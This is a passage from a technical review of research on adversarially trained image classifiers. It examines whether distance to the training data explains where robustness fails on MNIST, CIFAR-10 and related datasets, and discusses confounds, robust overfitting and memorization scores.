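The filters aren't sufficient on their own. When Mądry and colleagues tried adding by hand the features they had found, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image. Full rounding works better, and a network that Eykholt and colleagues trained on ordinary images with every pixel rounded reached 74.64% robust accuracy at ε = 0.3. One difference is that rounding discards how far a pixel exceeds the threshold, while a thresholding filter passes it on.

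The collapse beyond 0.3 is a property of the Mądry group's network and not of the images, since networks with rounding can still tell most of the digits apart at 0.35. At that budget, the network with rounding but no adversarial training had 64.11% robust accuracy, and a network with both had 87.13%, compared with 34.88% for the Mądry group's network.

This suggests another test of the simpler account. Changing a black pixel has no effect on a rounding network until the change reaches 0.5. In every MNIST test with β = 0, the transformation and the attack together move a black or white pixel by at most 0.45, so rounding would undo both. The blind-spot attack should then lose most of its extra success, except what it gains through pixels that were already grey. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, the two together can move a pixel by up to 0.60, so the attack should work again.

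Thresholding also complicates the measurements. Below the threshold, a filter's output is flat, so its gradient is zero and gives a gradient-based attack no direction in which to move the pixel. This is a form of gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* discusses the suspicion that thresholding filters cause masking, but finds no consistent relation between the number of such filters and the presence of masking. If masking plays a part, the measured attack success rate on unchanged images is too low, and some of the rise after the transformation occurs because a brighter background makes adversarial examples easier to find. Zhang and colleagues used two starting points, which may reduce this risk.

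### What this leaves of the coverage hypothesis

A digit on a dark grey background is a valid image that the network classifies correctly, but an attacker can fool the network within the usual perturbation budget. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this attack lies outside the threat model of adversarial training, which protects only against norm-bounded changes to natural images. Still, anyone using such a network to read scanned digits would want it to be robust on a slightly grey page.

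In one sense, this is a failure of coverage. During adversarial training, background pixels took values between 0 and 0.3, and the network learned to ignore that range. The attack on a transformed image raises them to 0.35 or more, which the training did not cover. But this gap in pixel values has little to do with how many similar training images a test image has, or with its distance from the training images in an embedding.

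The experiment shows that robustness can collapse while D stays almost the same, so it adds no support for the claim that D determines where adversarial training fails. D may still matter among unchanged images, because s is zero for all of them and the shift can't explain why attacks succeed more often at larger distances.

The result is also hard to extend to CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues report this attack only for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and CIFAR-10 images have no uniform black background that a threshold could clean up. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) warns that MNIST results don't always carry over to harder tasks.

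The same paper describes an attack that the s + ε account doesn't explain. The attack rotates an MNIST digit by 20 degrees and then runs an iterative gradient attack on it. This evades both the Mądry group's network and a network that rounds its input. Rotation moves the edges of the strokes, so some pixels change from black to white and s is close to 1. The ball of radius s + ε then contains almost every possible image, so the triangle inequality no longer gives a useful bound. The background also stays black, so the attacker doesn't get the advantage that a grey background gives. Rotated digits could therefore be a better test of the coverage hypothesis, as long as the network classifies them correctly without an attack and their D is measurably larger. Another check would be whether adversarial training on rotated or rescaled images restores robustness.

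## Other explanations for the curve

Among unaltered test images, attack success tends to rise with D. This supports the coverage hypothesis only if distant images aren't easier to attack for some other reason. Such a reason, called a confound, varies with distance and also affects attack success, so the two can rise together even if distance has no effect. Some possible confounds are properties of the images, such as their class or how ambiguous they are. Others come from how Zhang and colleagues measured D and ran the attack. Not all of them make the curve steeper, and a few could hide part of a real effect.

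### Images that lie between classes

An image's margin is its distance from the network's decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) defines the smallest adversarial perturbation as the smallest change that takes the image across this boundary, so a perfect attack would succeed whenever the margin is within the budget. Margin is therefore a finer measurement of attack success, and comparing only images with equal margins would remove any effect of distance to the training data along with the confounds. The confound is whatever gives an image a small margin, possibly its position between two classes.

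Suppose the embeddings lie on a line, with the training images of cats close to −4, those of dogs close to +4, and the boundary at 0. A dog image at +3 is about 1 from the training data and 3 from the boundary, and at +1 these distances are swapped. For every dog image between 0 and +4, the two distances add up to about 4, so attack success rises with distance from the training data only because the boundary gets closer.

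A dog at +7 is also 3 from the training data, but it is much harder to attack because it is 7 from the boundary. Position between classes therefore makes the curve steeper only if most images far from the training data lie towards another class.

Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, argue that closeness to other classes is a major reason why adversarially trained networks still fail. They believe that narrow bridges between classes remain in the embedding, so a small perturbation can move an image across. To illustrate this, they trained a network on MNIST with a single-step attack and reduced its embeddings to two dimensions. For each of ten digits, they found the ten nearest images of other classes. Most of a digit's neighbours came from a single class, such as 8s for a 5. Each digit seems to have one main neighbouring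 class, but the search excluded images of the digit's own class, so it can't show that the neighbouring class is unusually close.

The same paper reports higher robust accuracy from a training method intended to remove the part of an image's embedding that points towards its nearest neighbour of another class. The published correction is

z̃ = z − λ · (⟨z, z\*⟩ / ‖z‖²) · z

where z is the image's embedding, z\* is the neighbour's, and λ sets the strength. But this formula subtracts a multiple of z, not of z\*. At moderate strength it changes the length of the embedding and leaves its direction alone. Removing the part along z\* would require z\* as the last factor and ‖z\*‖² as the denominator. The gains may be real, but it's hard to attribute them to better separation between the classes.

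In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied distance to a network's class regions instead of distance to its training data. A class region contains every possible image that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% probability. They started from random noise, followed the gradient until the image entered the region, and recorded the squared Euclidean distance between the starting and final images. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, this squared distance ranged from close to zero to about 600 and was generally larger for more robust networks. Starting from natural images gave slightly smaller distances that correlated strongly with those from noise.

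They attribute the differences to the number of dimensions that a region fills, which they estimate by the participation ratio:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

The λ's here are the variances, along D perpendicular directions, of images sampled from the region. d equals D if the region extends equally in every direction and 1 if it extends in only one. For an ordinarily trained network, d was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. It was about 250 for the most robust networks and about 10 for the natural images of a class.

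In a simplified model with ellipsoidal regions, each direction in which a region has no extent adds 1/6 to its expected squared distance from a random image. The ordinary network has 3,072 − 3,060 = 12 such directions, which add 2 in total, and a highly robust network has 3,072 − 250 = 2,822, which add about 470.

This account of robustness doesn't involve distance to the training images, but it compares whole networks, so it could explain why one network's binned curve is lower than another's but not why a single network's curve slopes upward. The distance to a 90% region is also much larger than a margin. A CIFAR-10 attack with ε = 8/255 can cover a squared distance of only about 3, and it needs only to give a wrong class the highest score. Robust networks usually give even correctly classified test images only 60% to 70% confidence, so reaching 90% for another class means going far past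 the decision boundary.

### Differences between classes

If one class is both harder to defend and farther from the training data than another, combining them produces a rising curve even when distance has no effect within either class. In a hypothetical example, attacks succeed on 20% of class A and 60% of class B at every distance, but the combined success rate rises with distance because the near bin contains mostly class A and the far bin mostly class B.

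| | Near bin: attacked images | Near bin: successes | Far bin: attacked images | Far bin: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 800 | 160 | 200 | 40 |
| Class B | 200 | 120 | 800 | 480 |
| Both | 1,000 | 280 (28%) | 1,000 | 520 (52%) |

The combined rate rises from 28% to 52% only because the mix of classes changes.

Attack success rates differ by at least this much between real classes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) report results by class for a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD. It had 93% clean accuracy and 67% robust accuracy on automobiles, but 65% and 17% on cats. By the formula R = A(1 − S), attacks succeeded on 28% of correctly classified automobiles and 74% of correctly classified cats.

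It is less certain whether cats also lie farther from the training data, because Zhang and colleagues don't break down D by class. *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot, 2019) provides indirect evidence by ranking the CIFAR-10 training images by how typical they are. One of its measures is how much a network's output for an image changes after further training on other data. The table below doubles the published percentages, because they add up to only 50% in each tenth.

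| Class | Share of the least typical tenth | Share of the most typical tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 22.2% | 4.0% |
| Dog | 18.0% | 6.2% |
| Frog | 4.0% | 13.8% |
| Automobile | 3.6% | 15.8% |

If each class were spread evenly, it would make up 10% of every tenth. Of the cats and automobiles in the least typical tenth, 86% are cats, compared with 20% in the most typical tenth, so the proportions in the invented example aren't far-fetched. With Xu and colleagues' attack success rates, the combined rate for these two classes would rise from 37% in the most typical tenth to 67% in the least typical. The rise would probably be smaller across all ten classes, since most are less extreme. The calculation also assumes that typicality can stand in for closeness in the embedding.

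Differences between classes can also flatten the curve. Carlini and colleagues found that ordinary networks classify the MNIST digit 1 with very high confidence, yet a small perturbation is enough to make them misclassify it. Most 1s are a single stroke, so they probably lie close to one another in the embedding. If adversarially trained networks are also easy to fool on 1s, these digits would raise the attack success rate at the near end of the MNIST curve and make it less steep.

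### Difficult and ambiguous images

Even within a class, some images are harder to classify than others. Carlini and colleagues used five measures of how well a dataset represents an image:

- Adversarial distance is the size of the smallest perturbation found that changes the predicted class.
- Retraining stability is how little the network's output changes after further training on held-out data.
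- Ensemble agreement is how similar the outputs of several separately trained networks are.
- Confidence is the average probability that these networks give to their preferred class.
- Privacy tolerance is how strictly training can limit the influence of individual examples before the network stops classifying the image reliably.

The five measures correlated strongly on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also agreed with human judgement on the first three, which were the datasets in the human study. About 400 people looked at grids of nine images from one class and chose either the best or the worst example. On MNIST, 25% of the choices for the worst image were among the tenth of images with the smallest adversarial distances. In a separate test, 50 people saw the same grids, and agreement was 80% on the worst image but only 27% on the best, compared with 11% by chance.

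None of these networks had adversarial training, but atypical images still needed smaller perturbations than typical ones. A binned curve for an ordinary network might therefore also rise, if ε is small enough for some attacks to fail. The slope would then reflect a general weakness of trained networks on unusual images, which adversarial training had failed to remove. Carlini and colleagues didn't measure distance to the training set, so their results only make such a curve plausible.

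An image may be atypical simply because the training set has few images like it, which is close to what the density version of the coverage hypothesis means by poor coverage. Typicality is a separate explanation only if the image would still be difficult however many similar images the training set contained. Carlini and colleagues give examples of both cases.

They call one group "memorized exceptions". An ensemble of networks classifies these images confidently, although the images score poorly on privacy tolerance and distance to the boundary. In Fashion-MNIST, the group includes shirts that look like dresses and sneakers that look like ankle boots. Adding more such shirts to the training data wouldn't make them look less like dresses. These images probably lie between the clusters of two classes, where both D and attack success are high, so they make the curve steeper.

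The other group, "uncommon submodes", consists of images that score poorly for privacy tolerance but well on other measures. In MNIST it includes all the 1s with serifs, which are rare but clearly recognizable. If attacks succeeded as often on rare, clear images as on ambiguous ones at the same distance, ambiguity would be a weaker explanation for the slope.

Mislabelled images probably have the opposite effect. Suppose a clear 9 has the label 3. It enters the experiment only if the network also classifies it as a 3, and an attack that changes the prediction to 9 counts as a success even though it corrects a mistake. The image may lie close to many training images of 9s, which would make its D small because D ignores labels. It would then add a successful attack at the near end of the curve.

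Some images seem to be difficult for networks trained in different ways. In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2023) measured how much of the permitted range of perturbations an attacker has to search to find an adversarial example. For ℓ2 attacks, they chose a random direction and searched for the successful perturbation that formed the smallest angle with it, then averaged this angle over 100 directions. They call this average adversarial sparsity, and a large value means that few perturbations succeed. On CIFAR-10, the average angle for an ordinary network was 0.180 radians, or about 10 degrees. In a sample of 100 images, the standard deviation was 0.144 radians, so some images were far more vulnerable than others.

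They then used an image's sparsity on an ordinary network to predict whether an adversarially trained network would classify it correctly. They report a "precision of 67%" at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally frequent. If this means that the threshold sorted 67% of each group correctly, it's a moderate improvement on the 50% expected from guessing. But precision usually means the share of positive predictions that are right, which depends on how many images the robust network gets right overall. They don't specify which network they used or whether it was under attack, but one network in their comparison had an ℓ2 robust accuracy of 67.3%. If they were predicting that network's results under attack, calling every image robust would have given about the same precision.

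Even a strong prediction wouldn't show whether images are vulnerable because the training data covers them poorly or because they are inherently difficult. If both networks learned from the standard CIFAR-10 training set, a test image with few similar training images could be difficult for both. The result suggests that the vulnerability isn't specific to adversarial training.

### Near-duplicates in CIFAR-10

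Barz and Denzler (2020), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found that about 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. These test images are very close to their nearest training image, and adversarial training has directly protected the same image or a very similar one. They should therefore lower the attack success rate at small distances and make the curve steeper overall.

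To see how large the effect could be, suppose all 330 near-duplicates fall in the nearest tenth of the test set. If attacks succeed on 5% of them and on 30% of the other 670 images, the success rate in that tenth is 22% instead of 30%, and the rates in the other nine tenths don't change. Near-duplicates can therefore create a dip at the near end of the CIFAR-10 curve but not a steady rise across the rest of it.

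The averaging in D weakens the effect further. In the earlier example with five neighbours at distances of 2.1, 2.4, 2.5, 2.9 and 3.1, D was 2.6. Adding an exact duplicate at distance 0 replaces the farthest neighbour and lowers D to about 2.0. With k = 1,000, one duplicate changes D by only about 0.1%, and Zhang and colleagues saw a similar trend at that setting.

A test image that exactly duplicates a training image is covered even under the literal version of the hypothesis, but its robustness is little evidence of robustness on new images. A near-duplicate with a slightly different crop or brightness can lie outside the training image's ε-ball.

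### Embedding length

Zhang and colleagues mention rescaling the features only for their comparison of whole datasets, so the binned curves apparently use the raw embeddings. The distance between two raw embeddings depends on their lengths as well as on the angle between them:

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2‖u‖‖v‖ cos φ

Suppose the training images of a class have embeddings of length 10 that all point in one direction. A test embedding of length 4 in the same direction is 6 away from them, while one of length 10 that points 10 degrees off is only 1.7 away. Dividing every embedding by its length would reverse the order, putting the first test image at distance 0 and the second at 0.17. The first image is farther in raw distance because the network responds to it weakly, even though the pattern of the response is typical of the class.

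Images with weak responses, and therefore short embeddings, often have a small lead for the correct class, which makes them easier to attack. Embedding length can therefore make the curve steeper if most training images produce long embeddings. If the training set also has many short embeddings, the effect can reverse, because short embeddings lie close together near zero. For example, two embeddings of length 2 are at most 4 apart. Images with weak responses would then have a small D and a high attack success rate.

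The rescaling in the dataset comparison wouldn't remove this problem, because the embeddings of two images can still have very different lengths afterward. Zhang and colleagues don't report the lengths, so it's unclear how much they affect the published curves or in which direction.

### Measuring distance with the network under attack

Half of the main plots use the adversarially trained network both as the target of the attack and as the feature extractor. This builds a link between D and vulnerability into the measurement. In a typical network of the CIFAR-10 type, the last average pooling layer feeds directly into the final layer, which computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features. Let g(x) be the lead of the correct class y over another class j:

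g(x) = (w_y − w_j) · h(x) + c

where w_y and w_j are the weights for the two classes and c is a constant. Let ḡ be the average of the same score difference over the image's k nearest training images. Because g changes linearly with the embedding,

g(x) ≥ ḡ − ‖w_y − w_j‖₂ · D(x)

Suppose ḡ is 8 and the difference between the weights has length 1. An image at D = 2 then has a lead of at least 6, while an image at D = 7 is only guaranteed a lead of 1. The inequality therefore guarantees large leads for images near training images of their own class. Distant images can have small leads, but don't have to. A smaller lead makes an attack easier, all else being equal, but the lead isn't the same as the margin, because vulnerability also depends on how fast the scores change as the attacker alters the pixels.

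The bias therefore makes the curve steeper. In this case, a large D partly reflects the attacked network's uncertainty about the image, so using D to explain the network's failure would be circular.

The plots with an ordinarily trained feature extractor avoid this circularity, since the inequality doesn't link one network's distances to another network's scores. Zhang and colleagues still see similar trends in these plots, so the inequality can't explain the whole slope. However, the ordinary network has learned to separate the same classes, so an image that is hard for one network to classify may also be hard for the other, and this difficulty could affect both the measured distance and the attack success rate.

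An extractor that had never learned these classes would be more independent, but it might also measure similarities unrelated to them, such as background colour, and so show a weaker trend.

### Distances in many dimensions

As in Schmidt and colleagues' data model, distances barely vary between points with many independent random coordinates. For Gaussian coordinates, the standard deviation of the distance between two random points, divided by its average, is approximately

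1 / √(2d)

where d is the number of coordinates. This is about 22% for 10 coordinates and 3% for 500. With hundreds of independent features, even the nearest and farthest test images would be at almost the same distance from the training data.

The embeddings can't be that random. On CIFAR-10, the distance axis for the adversarially trained embedding is marked from 1.0 to 4.5, so some images appear to be several times as far away as others. The features must be strongly related to one another, or the lengths of the embeddings must vary a lot. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images of a class have about 10 dimensions, which also suggests that distances between images can vary substantially, though they measured pixels, not embeddings.

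Concentration can still do harm by making real differences in distance small compared with accidental ones, such as those due to a network's random starting weights. If these accidental differences are independent of both the true distance and attack success, they flatten the curve. For a straight-line relationship,

measured slope = true slope × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the true distance and N is the variance of the accidental part. If the two are equal, the measured slope is half the true one. This type of error can't turn a flat relationship into a rising one. It could, however, make a feature extractor look worse than another that measures the same distance with less noise.

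### Leaving out misclassified images

The attack success rate excludes images that the network misclassifies without an attack. This makes sense for measuring attacks, but it removes a larger share of the images far from the training data if ordinary mistakes are more common there. In the following invented example, both bins start with 1,000 test images.

| | Near bin | Far bin |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without an attack | 50 | 250 |
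| Attacked | 950 | 750 |
| Successful attacks | 285 | 300 |
| Attack success rate | 30% | 40% |
| All failures, as a share of the bin | 33.5% | 55% |

The attack success rate rises by 10 points, while the total failure rate rises by 21.5. In the far bin, the network misclassifies a quarter of the images before any attack. Those images have no margin, and the ones that remain are probably easier than the original 1,000. If so, leaving out the misclassified images makes the curve flatter.

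Carlini and colleagues' networks were substantially more accurate on the more typical half of the test images than on the whole test set, so ordinary mistakes cluster among unusual images. Zhang and colleagues' procedure excludes 13% of the CIFAR-10 test set. If most of the excluded images lie far from the training data, the plotted slope understates how much less reliable the network is there. On MNIST, where the network misclassifies fewer than 2% of the images, the exclusion mainly affects the sparse bins farthest from the training data.

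The exclusion also changes the mix of classes. At the accuracies that Xu and colleagues report, an experimenter would attack 930 of every 1,000 automobiles but only 650 of every 1,000 cats. The curve would give less weight to cats, which are harder to defend, and the effect on the slope would depend on how far the excluded cats are from the training data.

These points don't invalidate the attack success rate, but it measures something narrower than the total failure rate, and the two can have different slopes.

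### Vulnerable images that the attack missed

The Mądry group's PGD results suggest that the measured attack success rate of 37.9% on CIFAR-10 is too low. Zhang and colleagues themselves put the network's accuracy under PGD below 50%, which requires an attack success rate above

1 − 0.50/0.870 = 42.5%

Of every 1,000 attacked images, at least 425 therefore have an adversarial example within the budget, but the experiment found one for only 379 and so counted at least 46 vulnerable images as safe. The Mądry group's own results imply an attack success rate of 47.5%, which raises the number of missed images to 96.

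Chance is an unlikely explanation if both evaluations used the same network and a similar selection of images. Even if Zhang and colleagues attacked only 2,000 images, as their rounded percentages suggest, the 95% interval around 37.9% would be about 36% to 40%. The Carlini-Wagner attack may do better than PGD on most images but fail on some where PGD would succeed, or its settings may have been too weak for this network.

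The effect of the missed images on the slope depends on their distance from the training data. Suppose the attacked images are split by distance into two equal halves, with measured success rates of 28.0% and 47.8%, which average 37.9%. The table shows what the true rate in each half would be if the overall true rate were 47.5%.

| Location of the missed images | Near half | Far half | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
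| None missed (as measured) | 28.0% | 47.8% | 19.8 points |
| Spread in proportion to the measured successes | 35.1% | 59.9% | 24.8 points |
| All in the far half | 28.0% | 67.0% | 39.0 points |
| All in the near half | 47.2% | 47.8% | 0.6 points |

If all the missed images were in the near half, the rise would almost disappear. That case is extreme, but there is reason to expect some imbalance in that direction. An attack is more likely to miss an image when only a small share of the permitted perturbations succeeds. Olivier and Raj found that this share varies greatly between images, especially for adversarially trained networks. If successful perturbations are rarest around images close to the training data, a weak attack will miss more of the vulnerable images there and make the curve too steep. The bars would then partly show how hard adversarial examples are to find, rather than how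 many images have them. Running a stronger attack on the images counted as safe would show how the missed ones are distributed.

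## Experiments that change the training data

An image at the far end of a binned curve may be easy to attack because it is ambiguous or belongs to a difficult class, rather than because it is far from the training data. Experiments that change the training data and retrain the network avoid much of this problem, because the test images can stay the same. For example, a blurry photo of a cat does not change when researchers add 500,000 training images, so if attacks on it then start to fail, the new training data must be the reason.

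None of the experimenters plotted attack success against D, so what their results imply about the coverage hypothesis depends on how each change to the training data affects the distances between test and training images.

### Longer training on the same images

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, changed only the length of training. They repeated the Mądry group's CIFAR-10 experiment for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, and tracked robust accuracy on the test images. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after they cut the size of the weight updates to a tenth at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting. Because robust accuracy fell while clean accuracy rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%, the attack success rate rose from 34% to 44%.

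The same thing happened on other datasets, including CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported clean and robust accuracies.

| Dataset | ε | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, end | Attack success, best | Attack success, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 32% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 34% | 44% |
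| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 47% | 60% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 41% | 71% |

The ImageNet figures at the end of training are uncertain, because robust accuracy fluctuated strongly from one epoch to the next.

A training image is its own nearest neighbour, so with k = 1 it lies at D = 0. Longer training lowers the attack success rate on the training images and raises it on the test images. But every distance, measured in pixels or with any fixed feature extractor, is the same at epoch 200 as at epoch 100, so distance to the training data can't determine the attack success rate by itself. It could still determine which images fail first, while the length of training determines how many fail, but Rice and colleagues didn't record how far the additional failures were from the training data.

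A larger network has a similar effect at D = 0. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a separate paper from their study of individual classes, reports results for two networks trained with PGD on CIFAR-100.

| Network | Training images, clean / robust accuracy | Test images, clean / robust accuracy | Attack success, training | Attack success, test |
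|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99% / 85% | 57% / 22% | 14% | 61% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (larger) | 100% / 99% | 59% / 24% | 1% | 59% |

The larger network is almost perfectly robust on its training images, but attacks on the test images succeed nearly as often as before. This is evidence against the local version of the coverage hypothesis, which holds that robustness spreads outwards from the training images. If it did, the test images around them should have benefited more.

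Robust overfitting may also have affected the published binned curves. The Mądry group's CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 45.8%, which is much closer to Rice and colleagues' result at the end of training than to their best result. A network from an earlier epoch would probably have a lower curve, and the slope might differ too.

### Memorization and influence scores

Xu and colleagues also looked for images that the rest of the training set covers poorly. They used two scores from earlier work by Feldman and Zhang. The memorization score of a training image xᵢ is

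mem(xᵢ) = P(correct on xᵢ, trained with xᵢ) − P(correct on xᵢ, trained without xᵢ)

The probabilities refer to repeated runs of ordinary training. Suppose the network classifies an image correctly in 95 of 100 runs that include it in the training set and in 30 of 100 runs that leave it out. The score is then 0.65. A score near zero means that the other training images are enough for the network to learn the label.

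The influence score applies the same comparison to a test image x′:

infl(xᵢ, x′) = P(correct on x′, trained with xᵢ) − P(correct on x′, trained without xᵢ)

A high value means the network's success on x′ depends heavily on one training image. According to Xu and colleagues, x′ and that training image usually look alike.

Computing the scores directly would require retraining the network without each image in turn. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, say this takes too much computation for modern datasets and list substitutes that need less. One substitute measures how consistently the network classifies an image correctly during a single training run. Its rank correlation with a score that requires many retrained networks is 0.85.

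The memorization score is in a sense a more direct measure of coverage than D. It takes labels into account, and it measures whether the network can learn an image's label from the other training images, not just whether those images are nearby. But a mislabelled image also scores highly, because the network can't learn the wrong label from the rest of the training set. Li and colleagues criticize existing work for treating rare but valid images and mislabelled ones the same.

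### Test images with one close relative

Xu and colleagues called a training image atypical if its memorization score was above 0.15, which was true of about 40% of the CIFAR-100 training set. They called a test image atypical if at least one atypical training image had an influence above 0.15 on it, meaning that training on that image helps an ordinary network recognize the test image.

They then trained networks with PGD and tracked their accuracy on both groups. On the atypical training images, robust accuracy reached about 80% for the ResNet-18 and nearly 100% for the larger network. On the atypical test images, clean accuracy gradually rose to about 40%, but robust accuracy stayed at about 10% throughout training. Memorizing an atypical training image helped the network recognize the related test image but not withstand attacks on it.

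For comparison, Xu and colleagues also selected typical test images. No atypical training image has an influence above 0.02 on these images, and ordinary networks classify them correctly at least 80% of the time. The table gives results for PGD training at the epoch with the best robust accuracy. For Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, they used 50 classes and ε = 4/255.

| Dataset and group | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success |
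|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, typical | 90.6% | 59.0% | 35% |
| CIFAR-100, atypical | 29.5% | 7.7% | 74% |
| Tiny ImageNet, typical | 97.5% | 85.3% | 13% |
| Tiny ImageNet, atypical | 41.5% | 9.6% | 77% |

At the epoch with the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, the network classified 40.1% of the atypical test images correctly, 10.6 points more than in the table. Robust accuracy on them was 8.3%, only 0.6 points higher, so almost all of the gain disappeared under attack.

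Xu and colleagues explain this with Schmidt and colleagues' result that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. A rare kind of image is like a small classification problem of its own, with only one or a few training examples. These can be enough for a classifier to recognize another image of the same kind, but too few for it to learn which changes to ignore.

This result supports the density version of the coverage hypothesis, in which a single close neighbour isn't enough to protect a test image. It is weaker evidence against the local version, because influence doesn't measure distance. Two photographs can look alike and still differ by many times ε in their pixels, so an influential training image that resembles the test image may be too far away to protect it.

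The comparison with typical images also doesn't remove the confounds. Xu and colleagues chose the typical images partly because ordinary networks find them easy, and some atypical images are ambiguous. Both factors would widen the difference in attack success even if coverage had no effect.

### More training images, less robustness

Xu and colleagues trained networks on all the typical CIFAR-100 training images together with 0%, 20% or 100% of the atypical ones, and tested them on the typical test images. For the ResNet-18, going from none of the atypical images to all of them lowered clean accuracy on this group from 92% to 85% and robust accuracy from 52% to 44%, and raised the attack success rate from 43% to 48%.

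With a fixed feature extractor, adding training images can't increase any of a test image's k smallest distances to the training set, so D can't increase either. All three versions of the coverage hypothesis therefore predict that robustness will stay the same or improve, but here it got worse.

Xu and colleagues attribute the harm to atypical images that resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple. If the network memorizes that plate, it learns to associate apple-like features with plates, and apples become easier to attack. The earlier nearest-neighbour formula, in which an image is safe up to (b − a)/2, gives the same effect, because the plate reduces b, the distance from an apple to the nearest image of another class, and leaves a unchanged. A distance that takes labels into account can therefore account for the result, but D can't.

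The evidence for this mechanism is less clear than the loss of robustness. Xu and colleagues measured what they call the cosine distance between the embeddings of typical images from different classes. For the ResNet-18, it fell from 0.66 when the training data had no atypical images to 0.59 when it had all of them, which they interpret as the classes becoming more mixed. But the formula they print is for cosine similarity, which is higher when embeddings point in similar directions. If they used that formula, the drop means the classes moved apart.

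They also designed a training method that gives less weight to an atypical training image when the network confidently assigns its perturbed version to a wrong class. An extra term in the loss keeps the embeddings of different classes apart. On CIFAR-100, this method reached 59.5% clean and 27.3% robust accuracy. Ordinary PGD training reached 56.9% and 27.4% at its most robust epoch, and 57.8% and 21.9% at its most accurate one. The method thus avoids the usual loss of robustness late in training, but its robust accuracy on the atypical test images was still only 8.7%, and no method in the comparison exceeded 10.9%.

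### Retraining on altered images

The blind-spot attack altered test images without changing the network. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* describes experiments that alter the training and test images in the same way and retrain the network, so that the altered test images are no more unusual than the originals were.

For CIFAR-10, the alteration is saturation, which pushes each pixel value x towards 0 or 1:

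x̂ = ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p) + ½

At p = 2, nothing changes. At p = 16, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.91 and a value of 0.4 becomes 0.09. The images look garish, but people can still recognize them, and ordinary networks classify them almost as accurately as before.

Adversarially trained networks respond very differently. When p increased from 2 to 16, robust accuracy rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%, and the attack success rate dropped from 49% to less than 1%. Lowering p to 1, which moves pixel values towards the middle of the range, reduced robust accuracy to 33.0%.

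Saturated images were much easier to protect, with the same number of training images throughout. If pixel distance were the deciding factor, they should have been harder to protect, because saturation generally increases the pixel distances between images while ε stays the same. Saturation also separates the classes and leaves few pixels that an attacker can push across the midpoint with a change of 8/255. Both effects would help a network regardless of how well the training set covers the test images.

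An extremely saturated image also leaves the attacker less room to change pixel values, because they can't go below 0 or above 1. The experimenters tested whether this explained the effect on robust accuracy by letting the attack go outside that range. Robust accuracy didn't change as it would have if this were the explanation.

On MNIST, rounding every pixel to black or white makes little visible difference. With Wong and Kolter's certified method, the robust error was 37.70% on the original images and 3.00% on the rounded ones. These percentages are upper limits on the true error, so part of the difference may come from a looser limit on the original images. Even so, the grey pixels at the edges of the strokes seem to account for much of the difficulty.

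Fashion-MNIST provides a similar contrast. After PGD training with the MNIST settings, which include ε = 0.3, a network had 81.2% clean and 65.3% robust accuracy, so the attack succeeded on 20% of the images the network had classified correctly. On a version of the dataset that keeps only the outlines of the clothes, clean accuracy was 87.2% and robust accuracy 86.6%, so the attack succeeded on less than 1%. Outlines contain less information, and ordinary networks classify them less accurately than the full images (88.3% against 92.7%). The 20% is also about twice the rate that Zhang and colleagues measured on MNIST with the same ε, which is another sign that Fashion-MNIST looked well defended in their comparison because they used a smaller ε for it.

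### Retraining on rescaled digits

Results in the same paper help explain the blind-spot attack. To test whether the distance between classes determines robustness, the researchers reduced the contrast of MNIST with the formula α(x − 0.5) + 0.5. On pixel values from 0 to 1, this is Zhang and colleagues' transformation with β = 0, but here the researchers trained the networks on the rescaled images.

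| Images | α | Resilience after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original digits | 0.970 | 94.6% |
| Original digits | 0.955 | 95.5% |
| Original digits | 0.932 | 94.9% |
| Rounded digits | 0.821 | 98.6% |
| Rounded digits | 0.809 | 98.6% |
| Rounded digits | 0.790 | 98.5% |

Resilience here appears to mean the share of test images on which the attack fails to change the network's prediction. In the blind-spot experiment, attacks with the same ε of 0.3 succeeded on 94.85% of digits at α = 0.8. Attacks on a network retrained on rounded digits with almost the same contrast succeeded on less than 2%. Zhang and colleagues used a different network, a different attack and unrounded digits, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

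Digits with reduced contrast are therefore not inherently hard to defend. This supports the earlier explanation that the network in the blind-spot experiment had not been trained on the grey levels the attack could reach.

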